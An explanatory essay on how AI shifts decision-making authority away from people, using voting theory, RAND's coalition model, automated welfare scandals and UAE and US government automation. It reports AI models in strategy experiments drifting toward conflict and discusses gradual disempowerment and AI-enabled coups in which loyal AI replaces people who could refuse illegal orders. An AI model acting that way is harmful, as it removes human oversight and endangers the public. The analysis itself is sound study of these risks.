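# How AI can shift decisive authority away from human decision-makers

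## What decisive authority is, and three ways it can leave human hands

Decisive authority is the power to settle which outcome a group adopts. The person who formally approves a decision often doesn't hold this power. A minister, for example, may sign what a department has already worked out. Software now screens job applicants, scores loans, picks suppliers and drafts recommendations for officials to sign. A committee, agency, company or military command can therefore keep its human members and voting rules while some or all of the power to settle outcomes passes to AI systems. This can happen in three ways: fewer people take part in the decision, AI systems join the group that decides, or AI systems determine which options people see.

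### A committee of five

For example, a charitable foundation might receive two hundred applications each year and have a committee of five vote on them by simple majority. The committee formally decides, but any three members who agree can determine the result. If three want to fund a new playground, the foundation funds it, however strongly the other two object.

Social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision, calls such a trio a decisive coalition. This is a set of participants who, if they agree, fix the outcome whatever the others want. *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) recounts that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced the notion in his monograph *Social Choice and Individual Values*. The members don't need to plot together. Three people who have never spoken outside the meeting room still form a decisive coalition if they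 have enough votes under the voting rule.

A group of four is decisive too, but if one member left, the remaining three would still carry the vote. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. The mathematical paper *Arrovian juntas* calls a decisive set minimal when it contains no smaller decisive set. On the foundation's committee, every group of exactly three is minimal, and no pair is decisive.

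A coalition can also be decisive in only one direction. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) first defines decisiveness for a single pair of options, calling a coalition decisive for *x* over *y* if its agreement on *x* puts *x* ahead of *y* for the whole group. If the foundation's statutes let any two members block a grant, two members would be decisive for refusing over funding, but they could not get anything funded. This cannot happen under the conditions of Arrow's theorem, where a coalition that is decisive over one pair is decisive over all of them. But vetoes are common in real organisations, and the distinction matters for software because an organisation may let it reject applications long before letting it approve any.

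All of this takes the list of options for granted, as does Arrow's framework. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the search for a voting procedure begins only once the alternatives and the people are fixed, but somebody has to fix them. The agenda is the list of options that reach the deciders and the order in which they come to a vote. The order alone can determine the result.

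Suppose the foundation has money for one project and three remain: a clinic, a library and a playground. Two members rank them clinic, library, playground. Two others rank them library, playground, clinic. The fifth ranks them playground, clinic, library. In votes between two projects, the clinic beats the library by 3 to 2, the library beats the playground by 4 to 1, and the playground beats the clinic by 3 to 2. Each project loses to one of the others, in the kind of cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the chair first puts the clinic against the library, and then the winner against the playground, the playground gets the money. The clinic wins if the first vote is library against playground, and the library wins if it is playground against clinic. As long as the members vote sincerely, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner without voting.

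### The right to decide and control over the decision

Voting rules describe who may decide, but they are a poor guide to who does. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what the organisation decides. In their example, shareholders have limited control over a board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

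Real authority moves down the chain when a subordinate has information that the superior lacks. If we apply their model to the foundation, the committee is the superior and a salaried programme officer is the subordinate. *E* is the probability that the committee has studied a case well enough to know which project it prefers, and *e* is the probability that the officer has. When the committee knows, it makes its own choice and can ignore the officer. When only the officer knows, the committee rightly accepts the officer's proposal, because choosing blindly could leave it with something worse. When neither knows, no project goes ahead. The officer therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

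In a hypothetical example where the committee masters 20% of its cases and the officer masters 90%, the committee settles 20%, the officer settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the remaining 8% lapse. Nobody has broken a rule, and the committee could have overturned any proposal.

How much the committee loses when the officer decides depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the share of its best possible result that the superior can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes through. Suppose the committee's own favourite is worth 100 to it. With a congruence of 0.9, the committee can expect 20 + 0.72 × 90 = 84.8, before subtracting anything for its own effort. With a congruence of 0.3, it can expect 41.6. The officer decides equally often in both cases, so a loss of real authority can do the committee almost no harm or a great deal. Outside the model, a committee that seldom studies its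 cases has little means of finding out how much harm the loss is doing.

Aghion and Tirole also examine the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgency, and having several superiors who must agree before they can intervene. Five volunteers with two hundred files and one free evening face most of these conditions. Delegation also has a benefit, since a subordinate who does not expect to be overruled has more reason to gather information. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, whose proposals stray from their superiors' wishes for the sake of perks, careers or an easier life. Their model still applies to an AI system in the officer's role, even though it has no career to further, because the model requires only that the system's proposal sometimes differs from what an informed committee would have chosen.

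Someone can agree with every decision a group makes without having any control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a character called Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig always wins because his neighbour wants the same thing. He even meets Arrow's technical definition of a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group's decision always follows. Similarly, software that has learned to predict what the foundation's committee likes could match its every decision without influencing any of them. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether the committee is following the software's recommendations or would have made the same decisions anyway. That depends on what the committee would have done if the software had recommended something else.

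### RAND's three mechanisms

In April 2026 RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, published *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, an attempt by the mathematician Alvin Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux to describe mathematically how authority moves from people to AI. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from the observation that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They study collective agency, meaning the capacity of people to shape outcomes together. In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux said they took social choice theory's account of how groups decide, added AI systems to the groups, and looked at how small changes affected the number of people and AIs in the decisive coalitions.

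The result is a formal model with proposed metrics for counting and comparing coalitions, not a measurement of real institutions. Moon and Boudreaux call the erosion of agency measurable, meaning that their metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making, but most of the measuring remains to be done. They recommend that researchers design the benchmarks, and Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that the "agency audits" meant for governments and companies were still in development. For now, the model is useful as a vocabulary, and its core is three mechanisms.

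Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people hold decision-making roles. It can happen when an organisation automates a task and the role that went with it disappears, even if nobody takes away anyone's vote. In a supermarket chain, branch managers once decided how much bread and milk to order, and now software places the orders. The same would happen at the foundation if it let software award all grants under a certain sum, or if it left two seats empty because software had reduced the work.

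AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision power and become part of the deciding group. Boudreaux says they "effectively" become members. A system needs no seat or title if an outcome depends on its agreement. For example, when someone tries to pay by card, the purchase fails if the bank's fraud-detection system declines it. At the foundation, counting a software score as a sixth vote would be an obvious form of AI enfranchisement, and a rule that no project below a certain score may receive money would be a less obvious one.

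In agenda control, the same people still vote, but an AI system determines which options reach them, or in what order. Someone looking for a hotel in a large city picks freely from the dozen on the first screen and never learns what the other few hundred were like. Similarly, the foundation's five members could vote independently on twenty applications that software had chosen from the two hundred. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle mechanism because people cannot object to the absence of options they do not know about.

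The foundation is invented, but the setting is realistic. The Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group critical of the Trump administration's use of AI, says AI already has a part in determining who receives federal grants and contracts. That doesn't establish who decides, because software can have a part in an award by replacing reviewers, counting as a reviewer or screening what reviewers read, and each of these moves authority in a different way.

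Authority can concentrate in fewer people without passing to machines. If four members of a committee leave and the chair keeps the whole decision, authority remains entirely human. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a forum post, distinguishes this concentration of power from a loss of influence by humans as a whole. The distinction may be little comfort to people shut out of the decision. Under RAND's model, human disenfranchisement is a loss in either case, because the model concerns collective agency.

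### Why small delegations can add up to a catastrophe

Suppose the foundation's software starts by discarding incomplete applications, and nobody objects. A year later it also ranks the rest, because five volunteers cannot read two hundred files properly. Two members then retire, and the foundation does not replace them because the ranking has made meetings short. The remaining three approve the top of the list in twenty minutes. Each change is defensible, but together they leave three people signing for grants that none of them chose.

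Boudreaux applies this reasoning to society at large. He told RAND that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, but thousands or millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything. He expects the shift to happen without a dramatic moment of loss, and it could feel like a convenience, even a relief, until AI had shaped every option in front of people. The matter belongs among catastrophic risks because someone reviewing any single delegation would find nothing wrong with it.

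The stakes are clearest in war. *AI as Strategist* (2026), which draws on experiments with AI in the role of military strategist, describes agents trading dozens of moves a day and models that drift towards conflict even when they are aware of the risk of escalation. It warns that commanders could become "helpless observers" of strategy made at machine speed. They would keep all their formal powers but lack the time to use them, an extreme case of the urgency Aghion and Tirole describe.

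Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to whole civilisations. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humanity could permanently lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. The process need not involve a sudden takeover or any AI system scheming for power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and those who insist on keeping people involved lose ground to competitors who do not. The forum post *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes this as a series of locally rational steps that no sufficiently powerful coalition can coordinate to stop. The argument is about where incentives lead, and Kulveit and colleagues note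 that individual people still guide most economic activity.

People can dispute the argument at several points. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. He acknowledges that many are sceptical of the assumption. AI systems can also gain power without disempowering people. Software that finds the foundation's members twenty good applications they would have missed influences the outcome, but it may leave the members better able to get what they want. Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations that he couldn't before. He still worries about accepting whatever a model gives him, so he writes down his own ideas first.

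It also matters whether people could reverse course. A foundation that regrets its software can appoint five new members next spring and give them time to read. The catastrophic case requires that people can no longer reverse course. Moon and Boudreaux point to several theories on which, past a certain threshold, people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to reclaim their decisions. The threshold is so far a conjecture, and the foundation has not crossed it, because its three members could still read the files if they chose to.

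## How to work out who decides

Finding out who settled one decision is easier than finding out who runs an organisation. A foundation's chair, treasurer and programme officer may honestly give three different answers when asked who runs the place. If they are asked who settled this year's building grant, they can check the applications, emails, minutes and payment. A map of authority therefore covers a single decision, and most organisations need several maps.

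### Mapping one decision

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix one decision, with its date, its possible outcomes and what happens if nobody acts. A decision that comes round every year is a good choice, because someone can map it again later.
2. List its stages. Six cover most decisions: proposing options, filtering some of them out, choosing among the rest, vetoing the choice, carrying it out, and changing the rules for next time.
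3. Name who acts at each stage. This means whoever did the work last time, who may not be the person the statutes name.
4. Find the sets of participants who can settle the outcome. Look separately for those who could push an option through and those who could stop it, because the two lists often differ.
5. Repeat the exercise at a later date and compare.

The table applies the first three steps to the foundation's annual grants twice, once before the foundation had any software and once after software had taken over the ranking and two members had retired.

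| Stage | Before the software | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | 200 applicants | 200 applicants |
| Filtering | The programme officer removes incomplete applications | Software removes incomplete applications and ranks the rest |
| Choosing | Five members, by three votes | Three members, by two votes, from the top of the ranking |
| Vetoing | Nobody | Nobody |
| Carrying out | The office pays the grant | The office pays the grant |
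| Changing the rules | The members amend the statutes | The members amend the statutes, and the supplier updates the ranking |

Software now sorts applications that the committee members used to compare for themselves. This change in filtering is at least as large as the reduction in the committee's size, but someone who looked only at the voting would miss it.

A clinic has to succeed at every stage to get money, so failure at any one stage is enough to block the funding. A programme officer who leaves an application in a drawer stops it as surely as three votes against it would. An office can also stop a project by paying so late that the builder goes elsewhere.

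The last row is easy to leave out because people don't change the rules on an ordinary day. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, published in collaboration with the IT company TCS, describes AI systems that compose sets of options for managers. It says executives become accountable for the conditions in which their staff decide, including when staff must act on an AI suggestion and when they may override it. In one example, a trading algorithm discovers a new pattern in the market. Someone has to decide whether the algorithm waits for a person to check the pattern before trading, and whoever decides this influences every later trade without placing any of them. TCS sells AI services, so the article's claim that these systems produce better outcomes needs independent support. Even if that claim is wrong, a firm still has to decide whether a person must check the pattern.

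A single map shows who decides at one moment. Boudreaux told RAND that the trend matters most and suggested three things to watch: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether the AI system handles one task or many. An organisation can note all three beside each map. If the foundation's members spent four evenings on the grants one year and twenty minutes two years later, the record should include that, even if the voting rule stayed the same.

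### Counting the coalitions

Where a stage works by voting, the fourth step is arithmetic. The counts that follow are original calculations for the invented foundation and do not come from RAND.

The original committee has five members and a quota of three votes. Each member is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible coalitions, including the empty one. Ten of these have three members, five have four, and one has all five. These 16 coalitions are decisive, but only the ten with three members are minimal.

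These numbers describe the committee as a whole. The Banzhaf index measures one member's power as the share of cases in which that member is pivotal, meaning that a change in their vote would change the outcome.

The four members other than the chair can vote yes or no in 16 different ways. In five of these, at most one votes yes, so the grant fails however the chair votes. In another five, three or four vote yes, so it passes however the chair votes. In the remaining six, exactly two vote yes, so the chair's vote decides the outcome. The chair's index is therefore 6 of 16, or 37.5%. Every member's vote counts equally, so every member has the same index. Some writers rescale the indices to add up to one, which would give each member a fifth.

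The index is most useful when votes are unequal. Suppose three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2% of a company, and a decision needs 51%. Any two can pass it, and none can pass it alone. Each is pivotal in 2 of the 4 ways the other two can vote, so the shareholder with 2% has as much voting power as either of the others. An organisation that gives software "only a small weight" in a decision should do this calculation before assuming that the software has little influence.

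### RAND's three measures

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures of how decision-making power shifts. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which sets of participants can settle an outcome. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, which shows how few participants are enough. The third is their composition, in particular how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

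Telling even simple voting rules apart takes all three. The next table compares five rules for the same five people. Under the fourth rule, a grant needs three votes, including the treasurer's. The coalitions listed are those that can get a grant approved.

| Rule for approving a grant | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Size of each minimal coalition | Cases in which a member is pivotal, out of 16 |
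|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three members | 16 | 10 | 3 | 6 for each member |
| Any four members | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 for each member |
| All five members | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 for each member |
| Three members, including the treasurer | 11 | 6 | 3 | 11 for the treasurer, 3 for each other member |
| The chair alone | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 for the chair, 0 for the others |

Majority rule and rule by the chair alone both have 16 decisive coalitions. Whenever the five people split into two camps, exactly one camp wins under either rule, so half of the 32 coalitions are decisive. Someone who tracked only the total would therefore miss a change from majority rule to rule by the chair.

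When the chair takes over, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to one. But the number is also one when all five members must agree, which is nearly the opposite of rule by the chair. The size of the minimal coalition distinguishes the two cases, since it has one member when the chair rules and five when everyone must agree.

Minimal coalitions have three members under both majority rule and the rule with the treasurer's veto, but the two rules differ in who belongs to them. Under majority rule, each member belongs to six of the ten trios, and no single member's vote is necessary. With the veto, the treasurer belongs to all six trios, and nothing passes without that vote. If software took the treasurer's seat, people could no longer approve a grant by themselves. Every number in the row would stay the same, so only a record of who the members are would show the change.

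The Banzhaf index can also be misleading here. When all five members must agree, each can block any grant but is pivotal in only 1 of the 16 ways the other four can vote. The index is low because it treats all voting patterns as equally likely, and if members voted at random, someone else would nearly always block the grant.

Moon and Boudreaux hope that repeating the three measures over time will let organisations compare changes in different fields and notice when a gradual shift speeds up. They also suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the composition of coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

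### The end state and Arrow's theorem

In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, there is only one minimal coalition, and it is decisive for all choices. They offer this as a reference point, so that an organisation can ask how far it still is from the point of no return. The idea is close to Arrow's theorem, a result in social choice theory in which the single coalition has just one member.

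*Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2024) sets out the conditions of Arrow's theorem. A finite group faces at least three options, which its members may rank in any way they like. A fixed procedure turns their rankings into one ranking for the group. This ranking may contain ties but must be consistent, so if the group puts a clinic above a library and the library above a playground, it must put the clinic above the playground. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that every procedure meeting these conditions has a dictator, a member whose strict preferences the group always follows.

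One way to see why is to look at the decisive coalitions, which under these conditions form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. This is a strict way of sorting the subsets of a group into large and small. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* explains it with three properties:

- The whole group is large.
- Whenever the group splits in two, exactly one side is large.
- If two sets are large, the members they have in common also form a large set.

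We can now read "large" as "decisive". Majority rule on the foundation's committee has the first two properties but lacks the third. The chair, treasurer and secretary form a decisive trio, and so do the secretary and the two remaining members. Only the secretary is in both trios, and the secretary cannot decide anything alone.

A consistent group ranking requires the third property, as the cycle between the clinic, the library and the playground shows. Three members put the clinic above the library, and four put the library above the playground. Both groups are decisive, so a consistent committee would have to put the clinic above the playground. Only the two members who belong to both groups rank those projects that way. Consistency would require those two to prevail over the other three, but under majority rule they lose, which produces the cycle.

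If a finite group has all three properties, one of its members must be a dictator. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) proves this by repeated splitting. Suppose a group of five has the properties and is split into a group of three and a pair. One side must be decisive, say the pair. The next split sets one member of the pair against the other four people. If that member is decisive, that person is the dictator. If the four are decisive, the pair's other member must be decisive too, because only that person belongs to both the four and the pair. A larger group takes more splits, but in a finite group the splitting always ends with one person. Eastaugh recounts a proof by Fishburn that an infinite group can meet Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, but this does not apply to a committee, which has a finite number of members.

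Arrow's theorem limits what RAND's first two measures, the number and size of minimal coalitions, can detect. A committee of people that met all of Arrow's conditions would have a single minimal coalition containing one person, the dictator, even before any AI system arrived. If a machine then took the dictator's place, neither measure could fall any further, and only the coalition's composition would change. The two measures can therefore track the erosion of human authority only in groups that break at least one of Arrow's conditions. Most real committees do, including every committee that votes by majority on three or more options.

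### Does a single coalition mean that people have lost?

Some committees, like many juries, can act only if all their members agree. On a five-member committee with this rule, any member can block a grant, but only all five together can approve one. The whole committee is therefore the only coalition that is decisive for all choices. By that count the committee has reached the end state, even though all its members are people and none of them can be outvoted.

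Endriss and Grandi give a mathematical way to distinguish this committee from a dictatorship. They call a procedure oligarchic if there is a fixed set of members whose joint agreement is necessary and sufficient for the group to accept something. The decisive coalitions are then that set and every larger set that contains it, a structure known as a filter. The fixed set can have one member, three or all five. An ultrafilter is a filter in which one side of every split is decisive, which reduces the fixed set to a single member. The unanimous committee lacks that property. If three members prefer the clinic and two prefer the library, neither side is decisive, and the committee has no ranking of the two projects.

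Whether the unanimous committee belongs in RAND's end state therefore depends on the model's assumptions about disagreement. If a group must always produce a complete ranking and Arrow's other conditions hold, the end state means that one participant decides everything, which excludes the committee. The committee is included if a group may leave options unranked. In their summary, Moon and Boudreaux define the end state by the single coalition alone and mention neither a complete ranking nor a limit on the coalition's size or membership, so five people who must all agree qualify under that wording.

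This is a problem only for someone who uses the end state without the other measures. Size and composition show that the unanimous committee consists of five people, and they would also show the opposite case, in which the only coalition is a single AI system. If a foundation moved from majority voting to unanimity, its minimal coalitions would fall from ten to one, but this would not be a sign that people were losing control.

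A single coalition also doesn't make anything irreversible in itself. If the foundation's founder can amend the statutes, the committee could be back to majority voting by the next meeting, and even a chair with sole power could lose it. An organisation approaches a point of no return when the people who would want to change the rules can no longer do so. Counting coalitions at the choosing stage doesn't show whether they can, which is why the last row of the map matters.

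### What counting misses

The count assumes that members make up their own minds. Suppose one of the five is a retired headteacher, and two others always vote as she does because they trust her judgement. The count still gives ten minimal coalitions, with each member pivotal in 6 cases of 16, but the headteacher controls three of the five votes and so decides every outcome. Agreement alone doesn't show influence. Better evidence comes from meetings she missed, or from votes in which the others had to commit themselves before she spoke. The same problem arises if three members separately ask the same chatbot which project is best.

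Counting also gives every decision the same weight. Suppose the programme officer alone awards 36 grants of £2,500 each, and the committee awards four worth £910,000 in total. The officer makes 90% of the decisions but controls 9% of the money. Either figure alone would be misleading, and neither accounts for the people affected. A £2,500 grant may keep a village hall open, but the count leaves out the villagers because they have no part in the decision. It helps to note beside each map how much money is involved, who bears the consequences and how hard the decision would be to undo.

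Finally, a count of votes covers only the options that reached the vote. If software first cuts two hundred applications to twenty, the count still shows all 16 decisive coalitions but not the 180 applications the software removed. Whoever draws the map also has to check the filtering stage and record how many applications went in, how many came out and who set the test.

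## Fewer people taking part in decisions

An office can take people out of a decision by no longer sending them the cases, even if they all keep their jobs and votes. Human disenfranchisement, the first of RAND's three mechanisms, can therefore begin with software that the staff are glad to have.

### How cases stop reaching people

A hypothetical benefits office has ten officials who decide 1,000 claims a week. Each works 40 hours and spends 24 minutes on a claim. The office buys software that reads the documents, checks the sums and drafts a summary. An official still decides every claim, but now needs only 12 minutes for each.

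Next, the office lets the software approve or refuse claims that fit a standard pattern, and 900 of the 1,000 do. Officials decide the other 100, which involve missing papers or irregular incomes and take 48 minutes each. Two officials can handle these, so the office doesn't replace colleagues who retire or move away.

| Arrangement | Claims a person decides each week | Minutes per claim | Officials needed |
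|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 1,000 | 24 | 10 |
| Software prepares every file | 1,000 | 12 | 5 |
| Software also closes routine claims | 100 | 48 | 2 |

People can lose jobs and authority at different times, so anyone who tracks only staff numbers may raise the alarm too early or too late. Once software prepares the files, the office could halve its staff while a person still decides every claim. But when the software starts closing routine claims, people immediately lose authority over 900 of them, even if all ten officials keep their jobs.

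The job cuts can lead the office to send fewer claims to people later. Suppose a local factory closes and the number of awkward claims rises from 100 to 300 a week. The two remaining officials have 80 hours between them, or 16 minutes for each claim that needs 48. The office can hire and train more people, which takes months, or widen its definition of a routine claim, which takes an afternoon. If it widens the definition, even fewer claims reach a person, and most of the staff who knew how to judge them have already gone.

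AI can take over checking decisions as well as making them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect that as AI systems become more capable, their work and audit trails will become harder for people to supervise unaided. Institutions may then turn to AI auditors. In the benefits office, a second program would select the few closed claims for a person to review.

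### Cost, speed and competition

Institutions can remove people from decisions without anyone intending to. Bernardi and colleagues argue that once AI appears to do the work faster or better than people, a simple cost-benefit analysis may push institutions towards using it. Such an analysis includes figures for salaries and waiting times, but rarely for the chance that an experienced official would have noticed something odd about a claim.

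Automating decisions can help claimants. A parent who needs money for the rent is better off getting a correct answer in one minute than in six weeks. If most claims are simple, officials who no longer handle those can also spend more time on people whose circumstances don't fit the form, as the 48 minutes in the example allow.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect competition to drive automation in armed forces and AI companies, because these organisations fear falling behind their rivals. Civil services now hear this argument too. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, warned in May 2026 that governments that fall behind risk "a widening capability gap", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026).

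Officials can also have a personal incentive to automate. When the UAE announced that it would move half of its government to AI, it said it would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they made the change. This gives ministers a reason to automate a service this year even if another year of testing would serve the public better.

### A smaller committee and a shorter list of cases

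The foundation's committee can lose human participation in two ways, and they look quite different when we count coalitions.

In the first version, which involves no software, two of the five members leave and the foundation lowers the quota from three votes to two. Three people can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 coalitions. The three pairs and the full trio are decisive, but only the pairs are minimal. The two members other than the chair can vote in four ways, and in two of these they split, so the chair's vote settles the outcome. The same is true for each member, so each is pivotal in 2 of 4 cases, or 50%, up from 37.5% on the committee of five. The two who left have no power, so authority has moved to fewer people without any of it moving to AI.

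This result depends on the new quota. If the foundation had kept the quota at three, each remaining member could block any grant.

In the second version, all five members stay. Applications have grown to 1,000 a year, and the foundation lets an AI system settle 900 of them alone. For each of those 900, the only minimal coalition consists of the system and no people. The committee still decides the other 100 by majority vote.

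Someone sitting in on the meeting would notice only a shorter list. But if every pattern of votes is equally likely, a member who would have cast the deciding vote on 375 of the 1,000 applications now does so on about 38. On the committee of three with no software, the figure would be 500.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Such a minimum would have to apply to each decision, because a rule that the committee must always have five human members would forbid the first version of the committee but permit the second.

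The foundation's members can take back the 900 applications, since they decided which applications count as routine and can change that at the next meeting. They might also keep a right to recall any application before the letter goes out. That would give them formal authority over all 1,000, but their real authority would depend on how often they looked at the applications, as it did with the programme officer in Aghion and Tirole's model.

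### Home care, childcare benefits and Robodebt

Public agencies have already automated decisions about people's care and income, sometimes with terrible results. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, cite three of the best-known cases in an April 2026 opinion article.

Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess who was eligible for home care and how much they should get. People with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis suddenly lost 20–50% of their care. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that nobody, including its creators, could fully explain how the Arkansas system worked. Patients therefore had no reasons to dispute, as they would have had with a nurse. Courts eventually halted the systems, but by then some patients had suffered medical complications that adequate support would have prevented.

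In the years before 2021, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, relying on a self-learning system that treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. They ordered parents to repay tens of thousands of euros that they had never owed. Some families lost their homes, and the state took more than 2,000 children into care. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

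It is harder to say how far the Dutch system decided alone, because Ramos and Stojmenova Duh don't describe what officials did between the software flagging a family and the family receiving a demand. People still took part in the decision if the software selected whom to investigate and officials then examined each flagged file and could drop the case, but not if the flag led straight to the demand.

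Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules, not AI, to pursue 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in alleged debts. It took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, averaging put A$500 into every fortnight and made her truthful reports look false. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving notices they had no way to challenge. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found the programme "neither fair nor legal".

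Robodebt shows that people can lose their part in a decision without any machine exercising judgement. A caseworker who asked the student for her payslips would have seen the mistake. The scheme moved authority over her case from caseworkers to the designers of the rule, who never met her. A self-learning system derives the weight of each factor from past data, so even its designers may not have chosen those weights.

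In the Dutch and Australian cases, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the burden of proof also shifted to citizens, who had to show that they had done nothing wrong. This is because, when no caseworker checks a claim before the demand for payment goes out, the first person to check it properly may be the one who has to pay. People with little time, little money or a poor command of the language are the least able to check it.

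Courts, an inquiry and a political crisis eventually led to corrections that caseworkers might have made at the start. So people in all three countries could still change the rules, but those who did were mostly outside the agencies concerned. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh selected these cases to argue against the UAE's plan, and they give no error rates for the nurses and officials who did the work before. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether software makes mistakes more often than people do.

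### Plans and results in the UAE and at the GSA

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the UAE's plan for agentic AI reckless. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. As first announced in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the plan was to move half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The stated aims were lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services.

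The first results were more modest. In May 2026 the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them as mostly assisting staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employees who answer the public. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's committee, has said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. But his own ministry plans to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions to agentic AI.

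By September the first phase was complete. It consisted of building staff skills, surveying government services and setting priorities, according to *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The projects that ministries submitted had not yet launched.

In November the cabinet approved a strategy with softer wording. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the target as "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures. The strategy also includes training 80,000 federal employees and cutting the time government operations take by at least half.

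An official who asks an agent to find the right regulation and then decides the case herself could count towards that target. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the company Reem Finance, makes a similar point in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thinks 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users, but that problems of trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The UAE could therefore reach its 50% with people taking part in nearly every important decision or in very few of them, and we couldn't tell which from the percentage alone.

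The General Services Administration (GSA) handles purchasing and buildings for the US federal government. Its Million Hour Challenge aims to shift a total of one million hours from manual, low-value work to more useful work over fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to MeriTalk. That equals the work of about 280 people for two years, based on the 1,800 hours a year that Davidson and colleagues give as the average for an American worker.

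According to FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours*, the agency's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that by June 2026 automation had saved about 400,000 hours and process changes that employees had identified had saved another 500,000. He also said that 70% of the workforce regularly used AI, up from 15% at the start of the Trump administration. These are the agency's own figures, and more than half of the claimed saving did not come directly from automation.

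Many employees of the General Services Administration (GSA) left before the challenge began. Government Executive (2025) reported that at least 2,100 had accepted the administration's deferred resignation offer. Savage Minds' commentary *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* puts the total reduction at nearly 40% of staff since October 2024. Stephen Ehikian, who was running the agency in July 2025, said its AI tools were "not about eliminating workers" but about removing drudgery. That may be true of the tools, but an agency that has already lost so many staff has a stronger reason to automate the remaining work, including decisions, and may find it hard to keep people involved even if it wants to.

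Hours saved are a poor measure of how much authority has shifted. Someone at an agency can spend an afternoon copying invoices into a database without deciding anything, then approve a large contract in one minute. Software that took over the copying would save hours without replacing a human decision, while software that took over the approval would replace one and save only a minute. Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) quotes Lynch as aiming at "repetitive, manual workflows", which sounds more like the copying, but someone would have to count the decisions handed to software to find out.

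### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Besides judging individual cases, people can refuse to carry out orders. Davidson and colleagues base their warning about coups on this ability to refuse. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and a workforce to keep the economy going. Because these people can refuse, power is never entirely in one person's hands. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace them with systems loyal to that leader alone. The leader could then have illegal orders carried out without relying on anyone who might object.

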